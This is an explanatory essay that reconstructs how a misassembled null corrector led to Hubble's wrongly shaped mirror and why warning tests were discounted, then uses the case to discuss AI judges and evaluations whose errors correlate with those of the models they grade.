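# The Hubble mirror flaw and what it teaches about AI evaluations

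## How Hubble's mirror was polished to the wrong shape

The space shuttle Discovery carried the Hubble Space Telescope, a joint project of NASA and the European Space Agency, into Earth orbit on 24 April 1990. Because the telescope would be above the blurring effect of the atmosphere, its 2.4-metre main mirror was expected to produce images ten times sharper than the best from the ground, but the first pictures were fuzzy. The contractor, the Perkin-Elmer Corporation of Connecticut, had polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape. It had guided the polishing with a misassembled instrument, then accepted the finished mirror based on measurements from the same instrument. Two other instruments had shown the error years before launch, but Perkin-Elmer had discounted both.

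The case is relevant to AI evaluations, which are tests meant to establish what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers often use one AI model to train or grade another, and a test with the same errors as the system it tests can wrongly pass that system. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what went wrong in Connecticut. The main source is NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), usually called the Allen Report after Lew Allen, who chaired the board of investigation.

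### The blur in orbit

NASA's specification called for 70 percent of a star's light to fall within a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, the same share of the light filled a circle with a radius of 0.7 arcseconds, which has 49 times the area. Tatarewicz explains in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission* that the telescope therefore could not do the two things that a telescope of its size was put in space to do. It could not pick out single objects in crowded fields, and it could not reach the faintest objects, because their light was spread too thin.

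Nobody suspected the main mirror at first. The telescope had other problems, too. Only three of its first 16 attempts to lock onto guide stars succeeded, and its solar arrays flexed whenever it crossed between sunlight and shadow. The operators expected to sharpen the image by moving the secondary mirror, the 0.3-metre mirror that sends light back through a hole in the main one. They moved it along the telescope's axis, then tilted it and shifted it sideways, but no position gave a sharp image.

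Computer simulations reproduced Hubble's pictures once they included a wavefront error of 0.5 wave rms at a wavelength of 547 nanometres. A wavefront is the surface that light from a source has just reached, and wave rms is its root-mean-square departure from the ideal shape, measured in wavelengths. At 632.8 nanometres, the wavelength of the red laser in Perkin-Elmer's tests, the same error is 0.43 wave. A badly shaped secondary mirror would also have produced a lot of coma, which smears images away from the centre of the view into comet shapes. The instruments detected no significant coma, so investigators suspected the main mirror.

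According to Tatarewicz, it took nearly a month, from late May to late June 1990, to convince people in the programme that the optics were at fault. The project manager announced the flaw on 21 June, and the press conference followed on 27 June, which NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* gives as the date of the public announcement.

### Spherical aberration and the hyperboloid

Hubble's mirror had spherical aberration, a blur that arises when light from the edge of a mirror focuses at a different distance from light near its centre. A mirror shaped like part of a sphere always has this flaw, because light from a distant star that strikes near its edge focuses closer to the glass than light that strikes near the middle. A detector at either focus, or anywhere between them, records a sharp core of some of the light inside a haze of the rest, and refocusing only changes which rays are sharp.

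Opticians correct spherical aberration by removing glass from the outer part of the mirror, taking off more towards the edge, until rays from the edge cross the axis at the same point as rays from the centre. In a telescope with a single curved mirror, the corrected shape is a paraboloid, which gives good images only near the centre of the view. Hubble's designers wanted a wider field, so they chose a Ritchey-Chrétien telescope, which uses two curved mirrors to correct both spherical aberration and coma, a blurring that grows away from the centre. Both mirrors are hyperboloids, and the main one is slightly flatter towards the edge than a paraboloid would be.

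The edge of a spherical mirror focuses light too close to the mirror. Perkin-Elmer removed too much glass in correcting for this, so light from the edge of Hubble's mirror focused too far away, an error opticians call overcorrection.

### How a null test works

A spherical mirror is easy to check because light from a point at its centre of curvature meets the surface at right angles and returns along the same path. An interferometer combines the returning light with a reference beam and records the resulting bright and dark fringes. If the mirror is a good sphere, the fringes are straight and evenly spaced. Where a fringe bends by one full spacing, the surface is too high or too low by half a wavelength, about 316 nanometres.

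This test doesn't work directly on an aspheric mirror such as a hyperboloid, because light from one point doesn't meet the whole surface at a right angle. Su's *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* describes the solution, a null corrector, which places extra optics between the interferometer and the mirror. These bend the outgoing wave to match the intended surface, so that the light strikes that surface at a right angle everywhere. A correctly shaped mirror then looks like a perfect sphere, and any pattern left in the fringes shows where to polish.

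The fringes therefore show only the difference between the mirror and the template. If the template is wrong, a mirror with the same error still produces straight fringes. Opticians knew this, and knew it was hard to prove that a null corrector was correct.

Earlier telescope makers had used refractive null correctors, built entirely of lenses. Perkin-Elmer concluded that these would not be precise enough for Hubble's final polishing, so it designed a reflective null corrector with two spherical mirrors and a small field lens. The larger mirror was less than 25 centimetres across and the lens less than 2.5. The design appealed because engineers could calculate the template exactly from the dimensions of the three parts, the glass of the lens and the spacings between the parts. The designers had also left room to measure those spacings at any time. The design's novelty helped Perkin-Elmer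 win the contract.

A Perkin-Elmer design memorandum stated that the performance of the complete instrument "cannot be periodically verified by a single test", so engineers would have to certify it from its separate components and the alignment procedure. Rodney quotes the memorandum in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, NASA's quality-assurance review of the failure. To meet the specification, the spacings had to be correct to 10 micrometres, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

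### The misplaced lens

Perkin-Elmer had already built such an instrument for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror. For Hubble it fitted a new field lens and changed the spacings, which it measured with three metering rods made of Invar, a metal that hardly expands with temperature. The rod that positioned the field lens was about 58 centimetres long. When its upper end was at the centre of curvature of the null corrector's lower mirror, its lower end marked where the lens should sit.

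The operator positioned the rod's upper end by focusing the interferometer's beam on it. The end was rounded and polished, so when it was exactly at the focus, it reflected the light straight back along its path and produced a recognisable interference pattern. The beam had to hit the middle of the rod, so Perkin-Elmer fitted the end with a field cap, a small cover with a hole at its centre. A nonreflecting coating on top of the cap was supposed to absorb any light that missed the hole.

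Some of the cap's coating had broken away beside the hole, exposing bare metal that reflected the beam as the rod end should have. The operator apparently mistook this reflection for the rod's. The top of the cap was about 1.3 millimetres closer to the interferometer than the rod end was, so the rod, and therefore the lens, was placed that much too far away.

The operator could not bring the lens to the end of the rod because the adjusting screws had no travel left. Spacers were inserted between the lens and the plate that held the lower mirror, which let the lens reach the position marked by the rod. That position was 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, or 130 times the tolerance. This was a gross error, meaning a mistake rather than a small imprecision.

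A second measurement with the same rod might have caught the error. On the 1.5-metre version, technicians could slip the rods in and out of the finished instrument, which was why Perkin-Elmer had chosen the design. But when the company modified the instrument, it lengthened the longest rod, used for the most important spacing, in one piece. That rod no longer fitted unless technicians took the instrument apart. Other ways of checking the spacing remained possible, as the board showed in 1990, but nobody at Perkin-Elmer remeasured it after the first assembly.

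Some parts of this account are more certain than others. Investigators measured the displacement directly. They found the null corrector still at the top of its test tower, apparently untouched since 1982. The board forbade anyone to move or adjust it, because it was one of the few pieces of physical evidence for the true shape of a mirror now in orbit. An analysis of possible faults left three candidates: a lens inserted backwards, a lens of the wrong glass, or a wrong spacing. A wrong spacing seemed highly unlikely, given the care taken with the rod method. But inspection showed that the lens was not backwards, and a measurement of its focal length, along with tests of two spare lenses from the same batch, ruled out the wrong glass. An optical measurement then put the lens about 1.3 millimetres from its proper place, and a mechanical one confirmed this to within 0.1 millimetre. The other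 spacings were correct.

The story of the chipped cap is an inference, because the records that would show what happened during assembly were missing. A NASA representative recalled approving paperwork on an anomaly of this kind, but the board could not find it. The Allen Report calls the sequence the most likely cause, and Su calls it conjecture, but it is well supported. The length the cap added to the rod was quite close to the measured displacement, and when investigators repeated the procedure with the original equipment, they found the mistake "quite easy, even probable". The measured displacement is enough to explain how a bad template produced a bad mirror, whatever caused the displacement.

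### Precise and inaccurate

Perkin-Elmer finished polishing in April 1981 and made the last test, after coating the mirror, in February 1982. The fringes were almost straight, and by the company's analysis the mirror matched its template to within 0.014 wave rms, better than the contract required. *Test And Evaluation Of The Hubble Space Telescope 2.4-meter Primary Mirror* (Montagnino, 1986) reported a surface figure of 0.008 micrometres rms and described the reflective null corrector as producing the wavefront "characteristic of the desired mirror surface". That was true of the corrector as designed, but the one in the tower had a lens in the wrong place, which made the corrector's template wrong by about 0.4 wave rms.

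Precision, in this case, is how closely the glass followed the template. Accuracy is how closely it followed the shape that the telescope needed. The mirror was almost thirty times further from the right shape than from the wrong one. (The Allen Report gives the 0.014 in one place for the wavefront and in another for the surface. Reflection doubles a surface error, so on the second reading the ratio falls to about fourteen, which changes nothing in the argument.)

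The size of the error can be worked out from two numbers. Optical designers describe surfaces of this family by a radius of curvature R at the centre and a conic constant K, which is 0 for a sphere, −1 for a paraboloid and below −1 for a hyperboloid. From the equation for such a surface, as set out in the *Handbook of Optical Design*, in *Mathematical Representation of Optical Surfaces*, the height of the glass at a distance r from the centre is approximately

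z = r²/(2R) + (1 + K) × r⁴/(8R³)

The first term sets the focus. K appears only in the second term, so if two mirrors have the same R but different K, their heights differ by r⁴/(8R³) times the difference in K.

The design called for K = −1.0023. The mirror in orbit has K = −1.0132, by the board's best estimate. The difference is −0.0109. At the edge r is 1,200 millimetres, and R is 11,040 millimetres, so:

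r⁴/(8R³) = 1,200⁴ / (8 × 11,040³) = 0.193 mm

0.0109 × 0.193 mm = 0.0021 mm, or about 2.1 micrometres

The negative sign means that the edge is too low, so the mirror is too flat. Tatarewicz gives a figure of about 2 micrometres, a fortieth of the thickness of a human hair. The terms omitted from the formula change the answer by less than a nanometre.

Nobody could have seen the error by looking at the mirror. Turning a sphere into the intended hyperboloid requires removing about 193 micrometres of glass from the edge, and Perkin-Elmer removed about 1 percent more. This produced a different hyperboloid that was just as smooth as the intended one.

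The missing 2.1 micrometres of glass at the mirror's edge produces a wavefront error of 4.2 micrometres there, or 6.7 wavelengths of the red laser, because light crosses the gap twice, once before reflection and once after. Setting the telescope to its best focus removes much of this error. For a full round mirror, the rms error that remains is the edge value divided by 6√5, or about 13.4, which gives 0.5 wave. Hubble's secondary mirror and baffles shade the middle of the main mirror, which excludes that area from the calculation and brings the figure down towards the board's 0.4.

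That single wrong constant accounts for essentially the whole failure. The mirror's radius was also off by 1.7 millimetres, but the board calculated that with the right conic constant the telescope would still have met its specification, even with that error and the small polishing flaws. Because the mirror's deviation from its design was so regular, opticians could make small corrective mirrors with the opposite error, and astronauts installed them in December 1993.

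### Guide and judge

To polish a telescope mirror, an optician tests the surface, removes a little glass where it is too high, and tests again. In the last phase at Perkin-Elmer, a computer-controlled machine did the polishing, and Rodney found that the machine's input data came from the reflective null corrector. Perkin-Elmer also relied only on that instrument's readings when it accepted the mirror's final shape, as it had planned to do with NASA's agreement.

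If T is the correct shape and E is the error in the template, the null corrector compares the mirror with T + E, so its reading for a mirror of shape S is S − (T + E). Each round of polishing makes that reading smaller. When it reaches zero, S equals T + E and the mirror is wrong by exactly E, however many rounds it took. A better polishing machine would have brought the glass closer to T + E, and averaging more photographs of the fringes would have reduced the random noise in the reading but not E.

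The acceptance test added no independent check, because it took the same reading that had guided the polishing. It checked whether S − (T + E) was close to zero, after the polishers had spent months bringing it there. The test would have caught a badly polished mirror, but a mirror polished well to the wrong template was bound to pass, and better polishing made the result more convincing.

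## The tests that showed the error and why they were discounted

Perkin-Elmer could expose the error in the reflective null corrector only by comparing it with something that did not share the error, either another template or an object of known shape put in the mirror's place. The company had one of each but used them for other purposes.

### The inverse null corrector

The inverse null corrector, built from a lens and a concave mirror, simulated the reflection from a perfect main mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective null corrector, where straight fringes would have meant that the setup was sound. Abe Offner, a former Perkin-Elmer employee, told investigators that engineers had intended the device partly as a calibrator, but Rodney found that the company used it only to check the corrector's alignment with its interferometer.

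Technicians made this check at the beginning and end of each test sequence, and the fringes were curved every time. In the notation above, the reflective null corrector's reading is S − (T + E). For a perfect mirror, S equals T, so the reading is −E, the template's error with the sign reversed. The board found this pattern in an image from February 1981, which showed an aberration comparable in size to the telescope's and opposite in sign.

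Misalignment also distorts fringes, but technicians can remove that distortion by moving the parts. This distortion remained no matter what they adjusted. Perkin-Elmer's Optical Operations Division, which made the mirror, blamed the spacing of the lenses inside the inverse null corrector. Apparently nobody measured the pattern to see how large a spacing error would be needed to produce it.

The suspicion had some basis. Witnesses recalled a waiver for a spacing error in the device, though the board could not verify this recollection, and in 1990 investigators found a mistake in its design calculations. But the mistake was small, and the device as built was accurate to better than 0.14 wave. Investigators also found a fringe image from June 1982 in an employee's notebook. When they repeated the test that produced it in July 1990, they got a virtually identical result.

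### The refractive null corrector

The refractive null corrector produced its template with lenses alone, so the misplaced lens in the reflective instrument could not affect it. Perkin-Elmer used the refractive corrector at its Wilton plant to bring the mirror within about one wave rms of the right shape. The company then moved the mirror to Danbury for final polishing, guided by the reflective instrument. In May 1981, the month after polishing ended, technicians used the refractive corrector again for one measurement.

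The technicians needed the mirror's radius of curvature at its centre, which sets the focal length. The reflective corrector could not measure this, because holes in the middle of its two mirrors hid the innermost part of the surface. The technicians therefore put a spherical plate of known radius in the central hole of Hubble's mirror and viewed the plate and the surrounding glass together through the refractive corrector. They aligned the plate using white light. The white-light fringes were too faint and brief to photograph, so several observers had to witness them. The technicians then switched to a laser and took pictures.

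The procedure required straight fringes only near the hole, so no one had to examine the fringes further out, which curved. Those who did notice the curvature attributed it to the refractive corrector, which they considered less precise. Several people analysed the picture by computer in 1990 and found 0.4 wave rms of spherical aberration, which matches the error in orbit. A mirror of shape T + E is expected to give this result when tested against a template of shape T.

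### Two weaker warnings

When the mirror moved from Wilton to Danbury, Perkin-Elmer compared images taken through the two correctors. The mirror was still rough, but this did not affect the comparison. The refractive corrector's reading is S − T and the reflective corrector's is S − (T + E), so they differ by E whatever the mirror's shape. It was also a good time to find the fault, because final polishing had not begun. The mirror met the requirements for transfer, and nobody noted a concern. The surviving records are too unclear to establish how visible the discrepancy was.

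After assembling the telescope, Perkin-Elmer checked its focus several times using a beam 0.36 metres wide (the Allen Report also gives 0.3 metres). The beam covered about 2 percent of the main mirror's area. The telescope was also lying on its side, so gravity distorted the optics. The board thought that careful analysis of the data might have revealed the problem. These checks are the weakest of the four warnings, because the company had fair reasons not to trust such a small sample as a test of the mirror's shape.

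### "Certified" and "uncertified"

Perkin-Elmer's engineers discounted the conflicting images because they regarded the reflective null corrector as "certified" and the other two instruments as "uncertified". According to the Allen Report, nobody had defined the terms, and the board found no document certifying the reflective corrector.

The engineers seem to have used "certification" to mean that they had measured the parts and spacings with great care. Rodney quotes a company report from June 1983 that describes it this way.

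Witnesses told investigators that they had absolute confidence in the reflective corrector's pedigree and considerably less in the refractive corrector's. Rodney could not substantiate either view and concluded that neither instrument had an acceptable pedigree by normal aerospace standards. The limited paperwork was better for the refractive corrector, which the engineers distrusted. Quality inspectors had witnessed its final assembly, but there is no evidence that any had witnessed the reflective corrector's. Perkin-Elmer had classed the reflective corrector as standard test equipment, which exempted it from the documentation and review required for flight hardware.

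The argument would have been unsound even with better paperwork, because certifying an instrument from its parts and spacings assumes that the spacings were measured correctly, and the curved fringes were evidence of a measurement error.

### Weighing a coarse test against a fine one

The engineers also had a more serious argument, that only the reflective corrector could measure the mirror to 0.01 wave rms. A coarser instrument cannot confirm a measurement that fine, but it can show that the measurement is wrong if the two differ by more than the coarser instrument's own error. A kitchen scale cannot distinguish a 1,000-gram parcel from a 1,001-gram one. But if it reads 1,400 grams when a laboratory balance reads 1,000, its usual error of a few grams does not explain the difference.

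Suppose that two working instruments have typical errors a and b, with independent causes. Their readings should then differ by roughly √(a² + b²). With 0.01 wave for the reflective corrector, and the board's accuracies of 0.02 wave for the refractive corrector and 0.14 for the inverse one, the expected differences are:

Refractive: √(0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.022 wave

Inverse: √(0.14² + 0.01²) = 0.14 wave

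The actual discrepancy was about 0.4 wave, which is 18 times the expected difference for the refractive corrector and about three times that for the inverse corrector. The reflective corrector's greater precision barely changes either ratio. The refractive corrector's evidence was nearly decisive by itself. The inverse corrector's evidence was weaker, but its error was at most 0.14 wave, so the discrepancy may have been more than three times the expected difference.

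These accuracies come from analyses done for the 1990 investigation. In 1981 an engineer could honestly have said that nobody knew how accurate the other two instruments were, and without knowing their error, nobody could use their results to refute the reflective corrector's. The sensible response was to work out the error, as the investigators later did, or to remeasure the reflective corrector.

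Having two warnings made the case for doing so stronger. If the reflective corrector had been right, the other two instruments, which were separate devices of different design, would both have had to be wrong by matching amounts. A single mistake in the reflective corrector explained both sets of fringes.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a sense of how much this matters. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an instrument of this kind has a 1 percent chance of being misassembled. If it is misassembled, there is a 90 percent chance that both warnings appear, and if it is sound, the chance is 0.1 percent. Then:

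Misassembled, with both warnings: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

Sound, with both warnings: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

Chance of misassembly, given both warnings: 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099) = 0.90

Someone who was 99 percent sure that the instrument was right should therefore become about 90 percent sure that it is wrong. Confidence in the reflective corrector was a reason to start with a low probability of error, but not to ignore the later evidence.

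The result depends heavily on the 0.1 percent figure, which is about right if each of the other two instruments has a 3 percent chance of giving a false warning, for unrelated reasons (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009). If one shared cause made both give false warnings together, the chance of seeing both would be 3 percent, and the probability of misassembly would be only about 23 percent. Because a space telescope was at stake, even that probability would have justified another measurement.

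The starting figure of 1 percent may also have been too low for the chance that a mirror is wrongly shaped for any reason. Roddier (1990), in *Mirror Aberration Communication*, reported that every main mirror his group had tested had some spherical aberration. The Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope had about 0.3 wave rms, which atmospheric blur had helped to hide. Members of Perkin-Elmer's Technical Advisory Group knew that spherical aberration was a common problem in Ritchey-Chrétien telescopes.

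### The checks nobody made

NASA had directed Perkin-Elmer to pay the Eastman Kodak Company to make a second main mirror, so that NASA could fly the better one. Kodak used entirely different methods. It tested its mirror with a refractive null corrector and a reflective one of a different design from Perkin-Elmer's, and the mirror matched both templates to better than 0.014 wave rms. The board had "every reason to believe" that the Kodak mirror's shape was correct.

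Perkin-Elmer's mirror also matched its own template to better than 0.014 wave rms, so this figure could not distinguish the good mirror from the bad one. Exchanging mirrors or instruments could have revealed the difference. Kodak's mirror would have produced curved fringes under Perkin-Elmer's corrector, as would Perkin-Elmer's mirror under either of Kodak's. Rodney suggested that the two companies could also have tested their correctors against one shared inverse null corrector. But they were competitors and exchanged little technical experience, and NASA did not use the arrangement to check Perkin-Elmer's approach. According to SpaceNews, Kodak finished its mirror in 1980, and it was in its shipping crate in Danbury when the flawed one went into orbit.

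No one tested the optical performance of the complete telescope. The usual method is to place a flat mirror in front of the telescope, send light out through the telescope and examine what comes back. To match the telescope's specification, the flat mirror would have had to be as large as the main mirror, and testing the flat mirror would have required a spherical mirror about 15 percent larger still. The board estimated that this would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly itself, and accepted that the test would have been very hard to justify.

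Kodak's losing 1977 bid included "final assembly testing" and the winning bid did not, according to testimony by NASA's deputy administrator reported in the Roanoke Times' *Other Hubble Bidder Would Have Tested Mirrors, NASA Says* (1990). Astronomy's *Techno-turkey* says Perkin-Elmer bid $64.2 million and Kodak and its partner Itek bid $99.8 million. These figures cover the whole bids, so the difference between them is not the price of the tests.

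Perkin-Elmer's defence is that a full test was too expensive and that the fault is obvious only in retrospect. The board conceded that its judgments benefited from hindsight. Even after the discovery, one expert called the size of the error in the corrector "astonishing", according to The Harvard Crimson's *NASA Committee Finds Root of Hubble Trouble*.

The board replied that a much less demanding test would have caught a gross error. People at the time believed that a test of the whole telescope was worthwhile only if it was as accurate as the tests of the individual mirrors. That belief repeated the mistake made with the null correctors, because a test for a 0.4-wave error doesn't need to be accurate to 0.01 wave. Roddier pointed out that an existing 82-inch flat mirror, nearly as wide as Hubble's mirror, could have been used for the test. Its imperfections would not have mattered, because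 opticians had already measured them.

People at Perkin-Elmer saw the need for another test at the time. On 21 May 1981, the same month as the refractive corrector's image, an internal audit team recommended testing the mirror again by a different method. It suggested a Hartmann test, in which opticians cover the mirror with a perforated screen and check where the light from each hole lands. The test was meant to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector", according to a passage that Rodney quotes. The team also proposed a simple test of the assembled telescope with a flat about 12 inches across.

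Rodney found no record of how Perkin-Elmer resolved the recommendation, but the company never made the second test of the mirror's shape. The later focus test had roughly the aperture the team had proposed for a test of the assembled telescope, but Perkin-Elmer used it only to check the focus. The board attributed the failure to act on calls for simple tests mainly to a "total lack of concern" that a gross error was possible, and partly to cost and schedule.

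Perkin-Elmer treated the secondary mirror differently. It verified that mirror's shape with two independent tests during manufacture, and the shape was correct.

### The closed division

Most of the people who saw the curved fringes lacked the authority to act on them. Perkin-Elmer's leading optical scientists, who were best able to interpret the fringes, did not see them. They had designed the instruments, but the Optical Operations Division made the mirror without them. The designer of both the original reflective corrector and the inverse one told the board that he had never been in the tower to see the device in operation. The board thought the division would probably not have discounted the data if he had followed the work.

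Some of the division's technical staff were deeply concerned that the conflicting data indicated a flaw. Their concerns reached the head of metrology (measurement) and the division manager, but nobody raised them outside the division. NASA engineers assessed some fringe images midway through the work, and Rodney notes that the images appeared to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods. If the images came from the reflective corrector, as the polishing data did, analyzing them again could not have exposed the error.

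Quality staff were in no position to catch the error. A cipher lock kept them out of the room where engineers assembled the reflective corrector, and Perkin-Elmer's product assurance manager learned of the work only when the corrector moved to the test tower. The company's quality representative could not go up to the tower's top platform, and mainly made sure that no loose objects fell on the mirror. For most of the work, NASA had one quality representative for two sites that ran three shifts a day, seven days a week. That person had no optical training and was told to leave the measurement area to NASA's engineers.

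Access alone might not have been enough, because most of the test procedures did not specify what correct results looked like, so someone without experience could not recognise wrong ones. Perkin-Elmer's quality staff also reported to the project manager, who was responsible for schedules and deliveries. The quality manager claimed to have objected verbally to the exclusion, but investigators found no written protest.

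The estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, the guidance sensors had serious problems, and NASA faced the possible cancellation of the project. The work at Wilton had taken 86 weeks instead of the planned 50. When polishing ended, Perkin-Elmer abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the project, apparently preferred to resolve issues at the lowest possible level and took problems that surfaced at reviews as signs of bad management. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* reports that John Mangus, a member of the board, linked the flaw partly to the management climate that preceded the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

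Cost and schedule better explain why people skipped some tests than why they ignored the results of others. Perkin-Elmer already had the photographs and could have analysed them properly for very little money, but someone first had to think a gross error was possible. The Allen Report therefore advises project managers to identify where a mistake could ruin the mission and to understand how accurate their critical measurements are. It also recommends giving quality staff an independent route to top management.

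Ten months after the board reported, the General Accounting Office, which investigated federal programmes for Congress, found that NASA's testing was still fragmented and poorly supervised. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the problems affected even the $60 million camera that NASA was building to correct Hubble's vision.

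## AI evaluations that share errors with the systems they test

The reflective null corrector passed Hubble's mirror because both had the same error. Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. A test that shares an error with the thing it tests cannot reveal that error.
2. Some AI evaluations share errors with the models they grade. The grader and the graded model may have learned from the same data, one may be a relative of the other, or developers may have used one grader for both training and testing.
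3. A good score from such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model is free of those errors.

If a model gives a wrong answer and the grader has the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct, just as the null test passed a mirror whose error matched the corrector's. Perkin-Elmer's corrector was still good at finding bumps and hollows in the glass, and a grader can still find mistakes it doesn't share with the model.

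The main uncertainty is how often and how strongly graders and models share errors. Most of the evidence comes from model judges, which are AI models that grade the output of other AI models. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive.

### Judges without an answer key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI judge grades when it can refer only to its own answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the existing benchmark MT-Bench. Six language models answered every question. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

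Five of the models then acted as judges. Each graded with no reference answer, with an answer it had written itself, and with an answer written by a person. The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. These are the results for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct one of two responses:

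| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o could grade answers to questions it could not answer itself when it had a correct answer key, but it graded them poorly without one. Another judge, Phi 4, scored −0.08, no better than chance, on the questions it had got wrong, and 0.75 once it had a human-written answer. The key's correctness mattered more than who wrote it, since GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had checked them. When the researchers put deliberate mistakes in the keys, the judges often rejected correct responses.

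This shows that judges grade badly on questions they get wrong themselves, but not that they make the same mistakes as the models they grade, since a judge and a model can give different wrong answers to the same question.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They compared the responses of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when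 their companies and architectures differed.

Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Every judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. More accurate models lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong, much as Kodak's good mirror would have failed a test with Perkin-Elmer's corrector.

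An AI judge does more than supply an answer sheet. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions that also existed in multiple-choice form. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because accurate models agree a lot without being related. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

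similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent of the time. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

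This is good evidence of a link but doesn't establish its cause. Settling that would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities, and nobody has a way to do this. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. If that trend continues, switching to a more capable judge may remove some errors but make the rest harder to detect.

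The problem is smaller when an evaluation measures what people prefer. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature on these tasks and concludes that well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another.

### Judges that approve too much

Some AI judges miss errors because they approve nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback to help the students fix their programs, then judged the feedback from all 14 models. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models.

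Most judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well judges catch invalid feedback, because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid and a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5 percent of the time.

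The study also contains a hint of shared errors, which are a different fault from leniency. If each of the 14 judges had independently caught 25 percent of the invalid feedback, a majority vote would have caught only about 4 percent, because seven judges would rarely have objected to the same item by chance. The actual majority vote caught 19.2 percent, so the judges' objections, and therefore their misses, fell on the same items more often than they would have if the judges had been independent. The overlap may have a harmless explanation, since some mistakes are easier for anyone to spot.

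### What a second judge adds

Adding a second judge can compensate for the first one's errors. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges' errors are correlated, meaning that both are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

Suppose that two judges each err on 10 percent of cases. If p is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both err on a given case is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p):

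Independent errors: 0.1² = 0.01, or 1 percent

Correlation of 0.6: 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent

Each judge alone is wrong 10 percent of the time. If each case has only two possible verdicts, the judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. When they agree, they are wrong 1.2 percent of the time (0.01 out of 0.82) if their errors are independent, but 6.9 percent of the time (0.064 out of 0.928) if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. In the correlated case, the second judge adds rather little.

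The same arithmetic applies when one of the two models is being tested and the other is judging it. If their errors are independent, the judge passes 10 percent of the tested model's wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.6 it passes 64 percent, and at a correlation of 1 it passes all of them, just as Perkin-Elmer's acceptance test passed the flawed mirror.

A correlation of 0.6 between evaluators' errors is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments, the three models averaged 92 percent accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they averaged 71 percent, with a correlation of 0.60. Five smaller models made many more mistakes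 on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

Part of the 0.56 may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent real errors on 5 percent of pairs, the judges would appear to be 91.4 percent accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of labels at random and found little change, but their judges averaged only 63 percent accuracy, and wrong labels matter more when judges make few real errors.

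Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a sturdier key, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

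9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

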